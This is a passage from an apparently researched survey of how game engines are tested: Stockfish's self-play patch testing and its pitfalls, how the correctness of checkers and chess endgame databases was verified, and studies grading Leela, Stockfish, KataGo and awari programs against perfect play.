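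Programmers disagreed about why the five patches had to be reverted. Deberger (2020), in *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, wondered whether the reversion undermined the assumption that small independent gains add up. In the same discussion, lucasart blamed repeated tries and abuse of the lenient rules for simplifications, but another contributor pointed out that the five patches had entered as improvements, not simplifications. Lucasart also objected that the short test's bounds at the time filtered out almost nothing, and he suspected that the five-outcome calculation was at fault. Van den Bergh answered that anyone could check the calculation by simulation, and added that most patches submitted to Fishtest are at best neutral. An earlier measurement had put their average effect at −1 Elo, with a standard deviation of 1, which would mean that only about one in six helps. When good patches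 are that rare, more of the accepted patches have passed by luck, so weak filtering is the most likely explanation. The developers reached the same conclusion and made the bounds stricter.

Interactions between patches are also a problem. In 2019 the Stockfish developers merged new values for where rooks stand best. A contributor had tested these values against an old version of the engine, and the values for the other pieces had changed before the merge. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20191106-1007* (2019) describes how the developers then tested the new version against the one just before it and removed the change when the new version failed.

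The measured gain of a patch accepted by the SPRT also tends to be larger than the true gain, because a match is more likely to stop during a lucky run. Adding up the gains from individual tests would therefore overstate an engine's progress, and the matches against old releases correct for that.

A test result supports merging only the code that was tested. Three minutes after merging Dubslow's patch, the developers removed another change because the two test results cited for it came from different versions of the code. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026), the version they had merged had passed only the long test, and with bounds that were too lenient for that kind of change.

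### Gains that depend on the time limit and the openings

A patch can help in fast games and hurt in slow ones. Next Chess Move's *Temporary revert previous patch* describes an early Stockfish change that gained 12 Elo at a very short time limit and lost 10 at a longer one. The second match was small, with a margin of error of about 10 Elo, but the gap between the results is too large to be luck. The developer attributed it to the patch trading accuracy for speed. Extra speed helps an engine more in very fast games, while accuracy matters more when it has longer to think. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that making the program 1 percent faster is worth about 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones.

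The opposite happened in August 2026, when a new evaluation network judged positions better than the old one but ran more slowly. It failed the lenient version of the short test, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses in 376,800 games. The developers then repeated the short test with a limit on positions searched instead of time, so that the network's slowness did not count against it, and it passed after only 22,812 games. It also passed two tests with very long thinking times. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), the developers merged it because of those results and because it took fewer resources to train. This was reasonable, since people who analyze games usually give the engine far more than ten seconds. But each additional test gives a useless patch another chance to pass, so it helps to be able to explain why a patch failed one test and passed others, as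 the developers could here.

The opening book limits the result in a similar way, because a match measures strength only in the kinds of position that arise from its openings. A patch could improve play in those positions but weaken it in a blocked position that a user sets up by hand, and the developers would see only the improvement. Stockfish's developers partly guard against this by also testing releases at Fischer Random Chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

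### Faults that both versions share

A match measures the difference between two programs. If both misjudge a position in the same way, neither can exploit the other's error, and it has little effect on the score. In a fortress, for example, the weaker side can hold out forever behind a barrier. If the old and new versions both evaluate such positions as winning for the stronger side, both will steer towards them with the better side and fail to win, so each loses as many half points as the other. KataGo's weakness against specially trained opponents likewise persisted through years of self-play matches.

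Self-play matches are unlikely to detect a rare fault, even when only one version has it. A fault that loses half a point once in 10,000 games lowers the average score by 0.00005. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 per game, the developers would need (2 × 0.25 / 0.00005)², or 100 million, games to detect it at two standard errors. Stockfish's announcement of version 17.1 mentions a fault that an earlier improvement had caused. It mattered only in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and one of the usual drawing rules does not apply, so no number of ordinary test games would have revealed it.

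An engine can also lose an ability that users value without the loss showing up in a match. In 2021 Stockfish's developers removed two pruning patches that they had already merged. On a collection of positions with a forced mate, the version with the patches found 1,246 mates within a million nodes, while earlier releases had found between 2,062 and 2,563. Removing the patches raised the number to 2,467, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210805-1441* (2021). An engine can win games without seeing the quickest mate, because a large advantage is usually enough.

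The developers have therefore sometimes decided against the match result. In November 2025 they merged a fix that stopped Stockfish from losing track of mates it had already found. The fix raised the number of mates found in 6,554 test positions from 3,337 to 3,437. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records that it passed the short test but failed the long one, with 19,423 wins and 19,519 losses.

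### Beating the last version without getting better

Accepting patches by self-play assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if version B beats A and C beats B, then C should beat A. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a developer starts with a program that always plays rock. A version that always plays paper beats it, so the developer accepts the change. The developer then accepts scissors, which beats paper, and then rock, which beats scissors. Each change won its match, but the third restored the original program.

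Adding up Elo gains from successive self-play matches can show progress where there is none. If chess program B scores 75 percent against A, C scores 75 percent against B, and A scores 75 percent against C, each result corresponds to a gain of 191 Elo. Developers who replaced A with B, B with C, and C with A would record a total gain of 573 Elo, although they would be back to the program they started with.

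Engine programmers have seen milder versions of this. In the discussion *SPRT question*, Fabio Gobbato describes tuning the threshold at which his engine discards moves that look hopeless. Self-play favoured a lower threshold, but the engine then did badly in a gauntlet, a series of matches against other engines. Robert Hyatt several times made his program look further ahead in certain lines, which seemed to help in self-play but not against other engines. Neither gives the number of games, so luck may explain part of the difference.

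Playing against an old release catches some of these cycles. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors would have lost a match against the original program, rock. A gauntlet covers more styles of play, but the strongest engine has few opponents that can test it. Stockfish has won most of the recent engine championships against independently written programs, so its gains carry over to opponents other than its own earlier versions. But those opponents play to win ordinary games, not to find positions that Stockfish in particular handles badly.

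## Endgame databases and how their correctness was checked

A match shows which of two engines scores better, but not whether either played a particular position correctly. When only a few pieces are left, a program can work out the correct result of every position and store it in an endgame database, which chess players call a tablebase. Engines consult these databases during games, and testers can grade an engine's moves against them. Nobody can check billions of stored results by hand, so the programmers who build the databases also face the oracle problem of having no easy way to tell whether a program's output is correct.

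### Working backwards from finished games

Programmers build endgame databases by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023) credits the idea to Richard Bellman in 1965. Hurd and Haworth, in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, trace the first computer-generated chess tables to Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis.

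A made-up game with six positions shows how the method works. Two players take turns, and a player with no legal move loses. Each result in the table is for the player whose turn it is.

| Position | Legal moves | Result | When the program settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | loss | at the start |
| B | to A | win | first pass |
| C | to B | loss | second pass |
| D | to C or E | win | third pass |
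| E | to D or F | draw | at the end |
| F | to B or E | draw | at the end |

The program first marks every position as unknown, except A, where the player to move has already lost. On the first pass it marks B as a win, since the player can move to A and leave the opponent without a move. On the second it marks C as a loss, because the only move leads to B, where the opponent wins. On the third it marks D as a win, because the player can move to C. The fourth pass marks no new positions, leaving E and F unknown. A player at E would lose by moving to D, and the only other move is to F. A player at F would lose by moving to B, and the only other move is back to E. Both players will therefore keep moving between E and F, so the program records these positions as draws.

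Chess and checkers programs apply the same two rules. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Once a pass through the unknown positions finds no new wins or losses, neither player can force a win from those that remain.

### Thirty-nine trillion checkers positions

In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began building an endgame database for its checkers program, Chinook. The rules of checkers let the team divide the work. Captured pieces never return, so a program can solve the positions with five pieces once it has solved those with four. Ordinary pieces move only forwards, become kings when they reach the far side, and never change back, so the program can begin with positions that contain only kings and take the others in order of how far the leading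 ordinary pieces have advanced. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team split the 8.6 trillion positions with five pieces on each side into 630 slices. The largest calculation covered 171 billion positions.

The program went through five steps for each slice. The times are rough averages.

| Step | What the program did | Share of time |
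|---|---|---|
| Captures | Settled positions with a capture by looking up the results in smaller databases | 15% |
| Lookups | Looked up moves by the leading pieces, which go to slices already finished | 24% |
| Other moves | Passed over the remaining positions until nothing changed | 20% |
| Compression | Packed the results into a small file | 1% |
| Verification | Checked each result against the results one move later | 40% |

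Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so the first step typically settled more than 60 percent of the positions. The third step needed over 180 passes in some slices.

To save space, the team recorded only whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw, not how many moves a win would take. By the mid-1990s it had solved all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces. The next stage was too hard for the computers of the time, so the team stopped until 2001. It finished the ten-piece positions in 2005, which brought the total to 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes.

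### Proving that checkers is a draw

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, more than ten million times as many as the database holds. So the team also searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached the database.

A proof that a player can at least draw must answer every move the opponent could make, but it needs only one good move for that player at each turn, so it doesn't have to cover every position. The team had to prove this for both sides. One of Black's seven possible first moves is 9–13, in a notation that numbers the 32 playable squares. White can reply 22–17, which forces Black to capture, and the team found by search that the resulting position is a draw. They also found that Black can at least draw after each of White's six other replies, so 9–13 leads to a draw. The team then had to show only that White can at least draw against Black's other six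 first moves.

A manager program stored the outline of the proof and chose which positions to examine next, while solver programs on other computers examined them. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues explain in *Solving Checkers* that each solver first ran an ordinary search of up to 25 seconds to estimate who was better. If the estimate did not favor either side too heavily, the solver then spent up to 100 seconds trying to prove the result. The manager at first treated an estimated advantage of one and a quarter pieces as a win, and completed an outline of the proof on that assumption. It then raised this threshold in small steps and filled in the missing proofs, until no result depended on an estimate.

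Repeated positions could have made the proof wrong. The program scored a repetition as a draw, so a position's result could depend on earlier moves. If the program saved that result and reused it when the same position arose by another route, it might count a draw by repetition that no longer applied. To prevent this, the manager did not save results whose dependence on repetition made them unsafe to reuse, and the solvers used a search method designed to handle the problem.

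In 2007 the team announced that checkers is a draw with perfect play. It had examined 19 three-move openings, and the searches covered about 10¹⁴ positions. The team kept only the upper part of the proof, about ten million positions, because the full version would have filled tens of terabytes. To follow a line beyond the stored part, a reader has to rerun a solver, which takes about two minutes per search.

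### A few thousand wrong results

The proof depended on the database, and one wrong result could spread to every larger position that led to it, so the team spent about 40 percent of the computing time on verification. For each position, the program listed the legal moves, looked up their results and worked out what the position's own result should be. If the stored result was different, there was an error. A check within each slice alone would have been much faster, but the team also compared each slice with the earlier databases, because a slice can be consistent in itself after taking a wrong result from a smaller database.

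The Chinook team's earlier databases, with up to eight pieces, had passed all its verification tests. In October 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice calculated the same positions with their own program. The Chinook team compared the two databases and found that they differed on some seven-piece positions. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error was in Chinook's database and affected a few thousand positions, which is roughly one in ten million of the about 35 billion positions with seven pieces. Hurd and Haworth say that the comparison found errors in both databases, but the paper they cite for this mentions only the error in Chinook's. The team found that error before starting on the nine- and ten-piece positions, which would otherwise have inherited it.

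Schaeffer and colleagues do not say what caused the error. The six-position game shows one way a database can be internally consistent and still be wrong. If a memory fault changes F from unknown to a loss during the calculation, the program marks E as a win on the next pass, because a player there can move to F. It never returns to F, since it treats wins and losses as final. Verification then finds no error, because the two wrong results support each other. A player at E can move to F, a loss for the opponent, so E passes as a win. A player at F can move only to B and E, both wins for the opponent, so F passes as a loss.

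Lake, Schaeffer and Lu described the original Chinook method in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations* (1994). They acknowledged that their check "does not detect isolated cycles" but thought the chance of an error extremely remote.

If the checking program applies the rules correctly to every position, loops like this are the only errors it can miss. It can identify a finished game without relying on any other stored result, so it will detect any that are recorded wrongly. Once those are right, it will also detect a wrong result one move earlier, then two moves earlier, and so on, through every position from which a player can force a win. The only errors that can remain are true draws that the database records as wins or losses.

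Storing the number of moves to the end of the game would expose such a loop. If E were a win in ten moves by moving to F, then F would have to be a loss in nine. But F can move to E, so its loss would have to take at least eleven. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. Trice and Dodgen's *The 7-Piece Perfect Play Lookup Database for the Game of Checkers* describes a database that stores these distances. Chinook's database did not, because the distances would have taken at least a byte per position before compression.

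A verification program can also miss errors because it shares a fault with the program that built the database. If both use a move generator that omits a legal move, they will agree on results that ignore that move. As with perft, a program written by somebody else is a better check. It also guards against random memory faults, which are unlikely to affect the same position in two separate calculations.

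Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the best way to verify a database was to compute it independently and compare the results. They twice offered to exchange data with another group that was computing the nine-piece positions, but the group declined. In 2004 they acknowledged in print that they did not know whether their new databases were correct.

Ed Gilbert, an engineer who wrote the checkers program Kingsrow, soon built a separate ten-piece database at home, covering positions with up to five pieces on each side. In The Checker Maven's interview *10-Piece Endgame Database Now Available* (2007), he says four computers took eleven and a half months to calculate it. A contributor to Trice's discussion *Checkers Is Strongly-Solved for 8-pieces* quotes Gilbert's figure of about 10.9 trillion positions, a little over a quarter of the Alberta team's total. Gilbert's database includes the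 evenly balanced positions that matter most to the proof, so a full comparison of the two databases would be a strong test, but he does not mention one in the interview.

### Hardware faults and checksums

A calculation that runs for months on many machines will also encounter problems unrelated to the program. While computing the nine- and ten-piece positions, the Alberta team had a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash, network errors and mistakes by the operators. The bad memory was harder to notice than the disk crash.

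The team used checksums to detect corruption in its files. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if the contents change. The team calculated one before and after copying a file over the network, and at least once a month the two numbers differed. It also stored a checksum for every 1,024-byte block of the database and checked it whenever the program read that block. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the block checks revealed a subtle bug in the program and occasional reading errors that the operating system had not reported.

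Checksums cannot detect a mistake in the original calculation, because an exact copy of a wrong result still matches its checksum. The consistency check caught some of these mistakes. Occasionally a slice failed verification even though the logs showed no error.

The size of the databases caused further faults. A 32-bit number can distinguish about 4.3 billion (2³²) positions, far fewer than the largest slices contained, so the team had to rewrite the program to use 64-bit numbers. Most compilers convert between the two automatically, often without a warning, and can lose part of a large number. Hurd and Haworth report a similar problem in the chess programmer Eugene Nalimov's statistics, which for a time undercounted draws by multiples of 2³² because of 32-bit limits.

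### How strong the checkers proof is

In 2007, the Alberta team gave several reasons for believing its result. It had checked its calculations for consistency, and other people had independently verified some of them. It had compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis and found errors only in the human analysis. It also argued that a single wrong result would be very unlikely to change the result of the whole game. An error in a position 40 plies from the start would have to carry back through all 40 steps, and at most steps a player has another move that is just as good.

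The consistency checks alone do not prove correctness, since the faulty Chinook database had passed such checks. Agreement with human analysis is some evidence, but that analysis covers few lines of play, and the best players were weaker than the program.

The argument about 40 plies is better evidence that checkers is a draw than that the proof is correct. The proof could rely on a Black move that actually loses when another move draws. Checkers would then still be a draw, but the proof would have a gap. The argument also works best for isolated errors, whereas a bug in the rules code could change many results at once.

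A loop like the one between E and F would not invalidate the proof, even though it makes the database record a draw as a win for one side, say Black. The part of the proof that shows Black can at least draw is still valid, because Black only needs a draw. The part that shows White can at least draw does not rely on a position recorded as a win for Black. The more serious danger is a lost position recorded as a draw, which could result from a mistake in the rules code or from damage to a file after verification.

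The conclusion that checkers is a draw is therefore more likely to be correct than any single entry in the database. Top players had also expected a draw for decades.

### Errors in chess databases

Chess databases have had a wider variety of errors. Hurd and Haworth collected them and found that many arose after the calculation, when somebody misused a correct table.

One of the errors in the calculation itself is known as the KNNK bug, after the ending in which a king and two knights play against a lone king. The side with the knights cannot normally force mate, but in a few positions the lone king is already checkmated. De Koning's program FEG failed to record these checkmates in endings where the longest forced win takes one move. Retrograde analysis works backwards from finished games, so FEG also missed the wins that led to these checkmates. The bug affected 7 four-piece tables and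 35 five-piece tables. It then spread to many six-piece tables that Marc Bourzutschky made with FEG before he noticed it. A consistency check that recognised checkmate correctly would have caught the error at the start.

Other programs had smaller errors. Software used by Wirth assumed that the winner always made the capture that led to a smaller ending, so some of his tables gave a distance to mate that was one ply too long.

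Programs sometimes got wrong answers from tables by reading them in the wrong format. Nalimov's tables, the most common at the time, stored the number of moves to mate in one byte for some endings and two bytes for others. The files did not state which, so the user had to set the reading program correctly, and the setting sometimes did not match the file. Kingsrow also lost a drawn game in a championship because of faulty reading code.

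A program can also misinterpret the numbers in an endgame table. Some tables count the moves to mate, while others count the moves to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth give a position in which White's queen can take a rook. An engine that treats one kind of table as the other keeps giving check instead, because the numbers make the position after the capture look further from the goal. Hurd and Haworth recommend that every file include a description of its format, what its numbers mean, and how its author produced and checked it.

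Nalimov ran a separate program to check each table, and it found faults in some of them. But he told Haworth that this program shared 80 percent of its code with the one that generated the tables. If the shared code contained a mistake about the rules, both programs would make it.

Wirth's tables provided some independent evidence that Nalimov's were correct. For every ending with up to five pieces, both sets contained the same number of mutual zugzwangs, positions in which each side would do worse if it had to move. Matching totals, like those of perft, are weaker evidence than a comparison of every position. They also do little to confirm the distances to mate, which were sometimes wrong in Wirth's tables. Still, Hurd and Haworth knew of no error in Nalimov's published tables, even though the tables were widely used.

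### Proving a database from the rules

Two databases can match and still be wrong if both are based on the same misunderstanding of the rules. In *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd avoided this problem by deriving the results from a written definition of chess. He used HOL4, a theorem prover. A theorem prover accepts a statement only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and the part of the program that enforces these rules is typically only a few hundred lines long.

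Hurd translated the official rules of chess, leaving out pawns and castling, into about 60 definitions. One lets a rook move between two different squares in the same row or column, and another prevents it from jumping over pieces. A reader can check these definitions against the rule book much more easily than they could check the code of a fast chess program. Small omissions can still make the definitions wrong. Hurd had to state that all the pieces are on the board, since otherwise the definitions would describe chess on an infinite board.

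HOL4 could not prove a separate theorem for each of hundreds of millions of positions, so Hurd stored sets of positions as binary decision diagrams, which compactly represent a set as a network of yes-or-no choices. He began with the checkmates and proved which positions White could win within one move, then within two, and so on until the set of winning positions stopped growing.

The theorem prover also prevented him from stopping too early. With a king, queen and rook against a king, the set of wins stops growing after six moves. But Black can sometimes capture the queen, and White may then need as many as 16 moves to win with the rook. The proof had to continue to 16 moves before he could prove in HOL4 that every win takes at most six.

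Hurd's calculation took about five hours and covered every ending with up to four pieces and no pawns. The totals agreed with Nalimov's. Hurd proposed that other programmers test their own tables against his results.

Hurd's proof still depends on his definitions matching the real game and on HOL4 and the computer working correctly. HOL4 also accepted results from BuDDy, a separate program that handled the decision diagrams, without proving each one, so a bug in BuDDy could lead to a false theorem. Because Hurd left out pawns and castling, the proof does not cover promotion or en passant, which have caused many faults in move generators.

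Sets of positions with more pieces do not compress well enough for this method. Hurd and Haworth thought it more promising to prove the program that generates a table correct, instead of proving results about individual positions, but they considered this too much work at the time for anything but critical systems.

*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* describes a program of this kind, written with another theorem prover. The proof applies to any game with a finite number of positions and moves that meets a few further conditions. It shows that the table lists a position as a win in n moves exactly when the player can force a win in n moves and no faster, and omits a position exactly when it is a draw. The proof requires every win to end in a finished game after a limited number of moves, so E and F in the six-position game could never count as a win and a loss merely because each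 label supports the other.

The author tested the generator on a simple Roman board game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. The proof assumes that the component storing the results works correctly, and the user also has to trust the tools that turn the proved program into executable code. For chess, the author planned to divide the work by the pieces on the board and remove symmetrical positions, but thought that even then the approach would probably not be feasible beyond four pieces.

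## Grading engines against perfect play

An endgame database lets a tester grade a strong engine one move at a time. The tester gives the engine a position from the database, records its move and looks up the result of that move under perfect play. Researchers usually count a move as an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that keeps the win is correct even if it wins slowly. They leave out positions that are already lost, because no move can make the result worse.

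### Two awari programs thought nearly perfect

Awari is an African board game in which two players sow 48 stones around twelve pits and capture them. A player wins by capturing more than 24. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) reported that perfect play leads to a draw. They used retrograde analysis to solve all 889 billion positions, which took 51 hours on 144 processors. Because their database covers the whole game, they could grade every move of a tournament, including the openings.

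The eight games between the programs Marvin and Softwari at the 2000 Computer Olympiad were graded against perfect play. Marvin chose a correct move only 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent, though people had expected both to play almost perfectly. Some errors came from the programs' books of prepared openings, sometimes as early as the third move. Marvin won the last game despite making 13 wrong moves.

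For these percentages, Romein and Bal used a stricter definition of an error than the chess studies did. They counted a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone, whether or not the result changed. In the first game all five wrong moves changed the result, but in the second only 5 of 14 did, and the rest only changed the size of the win. On average each program lost about a quarter of a stone per move. They estimated that at that rate either program would lose to the database by about 27 to 21.

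### Leela Chess Zero with three to five pieces

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on nine endings with three or four pieces. They used only positions where the legal moves lead to at least two different results, so Leela could go wrong in every one. They compared a strong network with a weak one trained for only 60 updates from a random start. Without search, Leela played the move its policy network gave the highest probability.

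Haque's thesis (2021), also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives the error counts for larger searches too. The table totals them across the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all.

| Simulations per move | Errors, weak network | Errors, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061,880 (10%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) |
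| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

Search helped both networks, but training helped more. The weak network made more errors with 1,600 simulations than the strong one made with none.

Errors became much more common with a fifth piece. Haque took a random 1 percent of the positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network erred in 1.86 percent of them without search, eight times the four-piece rate. With 1,600 simulations it erred in 0.028 percent, more than 60 times the four-piece rate with the same search. Part of the increase may come from Haque's choice of an ending with very long wins, up to 131 plies.

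Haque also grouped the positions by the number of plies to mate. Without search, the network erred most often at distances to mate that were rare among the positions, even when the mate was close. This suggests that it had learned rare kinds of position badly, but the evidence is indirect because Haque measured rarity in the database, not in Leela's training games. A search of 400 simulations removed the errors in positions with a short mate, but some errors remained in positions with a long mate.

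### Stockfish compared with Leela

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the test to Stockfish and to more endings. Without normal search, Stockfish 15.1 erred in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.32 and 1.07 percent.

Leela's lead depends on how the researchers mixed the positions. They tested every position in the three- and four-piece endings, but only 1 percent of the positions in the five-piece endings. Leela did better in most four-piece endings and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. Giving the five-piece positions their full weight would reverse the order in won positions, with Stockfish erring in about 1.40 percent and Leela in 1.65 percent. Leela would still be ahead in drawn positions, but only because of one ending (king, bishop and knight against king and pawn), which produced three quarters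 of Stockfish's errors in drawn five-piece positions.

Sadmine and colleagues also do not explain how they obtained Stockfish's choice of move without search, so it is unclear what they measured. They call this choice each engine's "policy", but Stockfish has no policy network. Its network only scores positions, so a tester has to try each legal move and compare the scores of the resulting positions, which is already a one-ply search. Leela's policy network picks a move from the current position alone. A closer comparison would have made Leela choose in the same way as Stockfish, by using its value network to score the position after each move.

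The engine settings raise another doubt. To give the engines similar strength, the researchers set both to a rating of 2850, which they describe as the highest available for Stockfish. Stockfish's real strength is far higher. Version 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists, according to its FAQ. The 2850 figure matches the top of a range in an older copy of *ucioption.cpp*, the engine's settings code. The rating setting exists to weaken Stockfish for human opponents or practice games, and the version 16 announcement describes it as a way to reduce the engine's strength.

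The rating has no effect unless the user also switches on a separate strength limit, which Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* lists as off by default. With the limit on, Stockfish converts the rating into a skill level, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). According to a code comment that amchess points to in *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), Stockfish then adds a fixed amount and a random amount to the score of each candidate move, so that it sometimes plays a weaker move.

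Sadmine and colleagues do not say whether they switched on Stockfish's strength limit. If they did, some of the errors they counted were deliberate, and if they didn't, Stockfish played at full strength and the rating of 2850 had no effect. Any handicap was probably mild, because Stockfish made no errors in 21,959 winning positions with king and rook against king.

Leela may also have been below full strength. In positions with a rook on each side, its network without search erred 0.34 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent in the earlier study by Haque and colleagues. A weaker network would explain the difference, but Sadmine and colleagues do not name the one they used. Their results show that both engines make errors in solved positions, but are poor evidence about which engine is better at endings.

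The researchers then let both engines search 400 positions per move in four groups of endgame positions. Both made far fewer errors, and Leela stayed ahead. But Leela had already been ahead in all four groups without search, and 400 positions is a tiny search for Stockfish, which normally examines millions a second. In *Chess AI*, however, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) found that Stockfish outperformed Leela on a famous endgame puzzle from the 1970s.

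Some of Stockfish's errors without search came in positions that look easy. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, it could capture the pawn in 87 percent of the positions where Stockfish erred, compared with 57.5 percent of those where it chose correctly. Sadmine and colleagues found this worrying but did not explain it. Stalemate is one possible cause. If capturing the pawn leaves the black king not in check but with no legal move, the game is a draw, but an evaluation network may still score the position as an easy win.

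### KataGo and half-point Go puzzles

Go has no endgame databases like those of chess because players add stones, so the board does not empty towards the end. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) instead tested KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles by mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) recounts that Berlekamp once beat a Japanese champion from such a position, then swapped colours and won again.

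The researchers had a program that solves puzzles of this kind exactly. It first finds the stones that nobody can capture and the territory they enclose. These divide the rest of the board into regions that do not affect one another, 29 in the largest puzzle. The solver works out every line of play within each region separately, which is far less work than searching all the orders in which players could switch between regions. It then calculates how much each move improves its region and plays the move with the largest gain. If no single move is clearly best, it searches among the leading candidates. The researchers also used modified versions of the puzzles, with safer walls between the regions, so that the solver could prove the regions were independent.

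They added positions from games the solver played against itself, as well as simplified versions of the largest puzzle. The table gives the number of positions in which KataGo's strong network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 118.8 | 123.8 |
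| Simplified largest puzzle | 371 | 369.6 | 370 |

KataGo scored higher on the last two sets mainly because they are easier. Most of the original puzzles have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the added sets often have four to ten. Many of the added positions also have less of the board left to play.

KataGo then played complete games against the solver. Starting from winning positions in the perfect games, it won 109 of 120 (90.8 percent). Husna's thesis reports that KataGo used 100 visits per move, while the later paper reports 500 for the same success rate. KataGo won every game that started from the simplified largest puzzle. A program that chooses correctly in about 98 percent of single positions can still lose one game in eleven, because it has to get a series of moves right.

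Many of the errors involved long corridors, narrow strips of open points whose values differ only slightly. KataGo often made a simple capture that was worth a little less than the best move. In positions from the perfect games where one gain was clearly the largest, KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move 97.6 percent of the time but a move with the largest gain only 85 percent. A tester who counted every lost fraction of a point would therefore report about six times as many errors as one who counted only moves that lost the game.

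### When more search makes the choice worse

Search sometimes replaces a right move with a wrong one. In programs that follow AlphaZero's design, each simulation tries the move with the highest total Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and

U = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability the policy gave the move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c sets how widely the program explores. Early in the search, U is large and the policy strongly influences the choice of move. As visits accumulate, U shrinks towards zero and Q determines the choice. If the policy is right and the value network is wrong, a longer search can therefore lead the program away from the right move.

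In an example from Haque, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn to d4 but only draws by moving the king to b3. Leela's policy gives the pawn move 35.6 percent and the king move 34.8 percent, so Leela plays correctly without search. But its value network scores the position slightly higher after the king move, at 0.146, than after the pawn move, at 0.105. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela plays the king move.

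The win appears only after both pawns have become queens. White's queen then gives three checks, and the last one also attacks the black queen behind the king. The value network scores that position above 0.99 but the positions leading up to it close to a draw, so the average rises slowly. Leela returns to the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations.

An engine can need many more simulations to correct a mistake. In one position with king, queen and rook against king and queen, Leela chose a winning move when given up to 36 simulations, but a drawing move when given between 37 and 80,187. A tester who tried only the usual settings would not have seen it return to a winning move.

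Chess searches can eventually reach checkmates or obvious wins, which correct the average. KataGo did not always recover in the Go puzzles. In one, it never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. White wins that puzzle with perfect play, but KataGo gave every move less than a 40 percent chance of winning. After 25,600 visits, it spent almost all its search on a losing move. In the modified version of the largest puzzle, KataGo switched to a winning move after 1,600 visits but later changed to a losing one. Its estimates for winning and losing moves were so similar that small fluctuations decided the choice.

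Husna and Müller doubled the amount of search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate on the puzzles rose at first and then fell. They took this as a sign that KataGo sometimes found the right move by chance. The fall may also be partly due to chance, because each main set had only 22 puzzles and Husna reports large differences between runs. Still, KataGo did not reliably solve the puzzles even with a thousand times more search.

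Stockfish can also fail because it uses rules of thumb to skip most moves. According to the Stockfish FAQ, it searches an average of about 1.5 moves per ply when searching to a nominal depth of 50 plies. It can therefore miss a short mate that a slower program would find by trying every move.

### Positions outside the solved region

The error rates from these tests do not apply to ordinary games. The chess studies gave equal weight to every legal arrangement of the pieces, including many that sensible players would never reach, and Husna and Müller's original puzzles are unusually hard. Testers also cannot extend the trend from three, four and five pieces to a middlegame with 25, where the problems are different and the engine was trained on far more games.

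Self-play results can show that engines also err in the unsolved part of a game. Perfect play from the same starting position always gives the same result. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out that both Black and White win games when these programs play themselves, so some of those games must contain errors, though this method cannot identify the wrong moves. The results also give a minimum for the share of games with errors. If White won 60 percent of a set of Go games and Black won 40 percent, at least 40 percent of the games would contain an error, whichever side should win.

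The same talk also lists Go as solved on boards of five by five and six by six points, and a variant called killall Go as solved on seven by seven. A tester can grade an engine on these boards from the first move, although good play there may have little in common with good play on the full 19 by 19 board.

Consulting a database during play hides the weaknesses that these tests reveal. Stockfish uses one only if the user supplies it. When the current position is in the database, Stockfish ranks its moves by the stored results, so a poor evaluation of that position no longer matters. To grade the engine itself, a tester has to switch the database off.

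The database can also introduce faults. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) describes a bug in the code that weakens Stockfish on purpose. That code relied on the moves being sorted by score, but with a database they were sorted by stored result. Stockfish sometimes crashed or returned an illegal move when a user combined the two features.

In the awari tournament, both programs had complete databases for positions with up to 34 stones. The games stopped once they reached that number, because both programs would have played the rest perfectly. All the errors that Romein and Bal found were therefore in positions with more than 34 stones, and a tester who checked only smaller positions would have found none.

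## Poker: removing luck and computing the best counter-strategy

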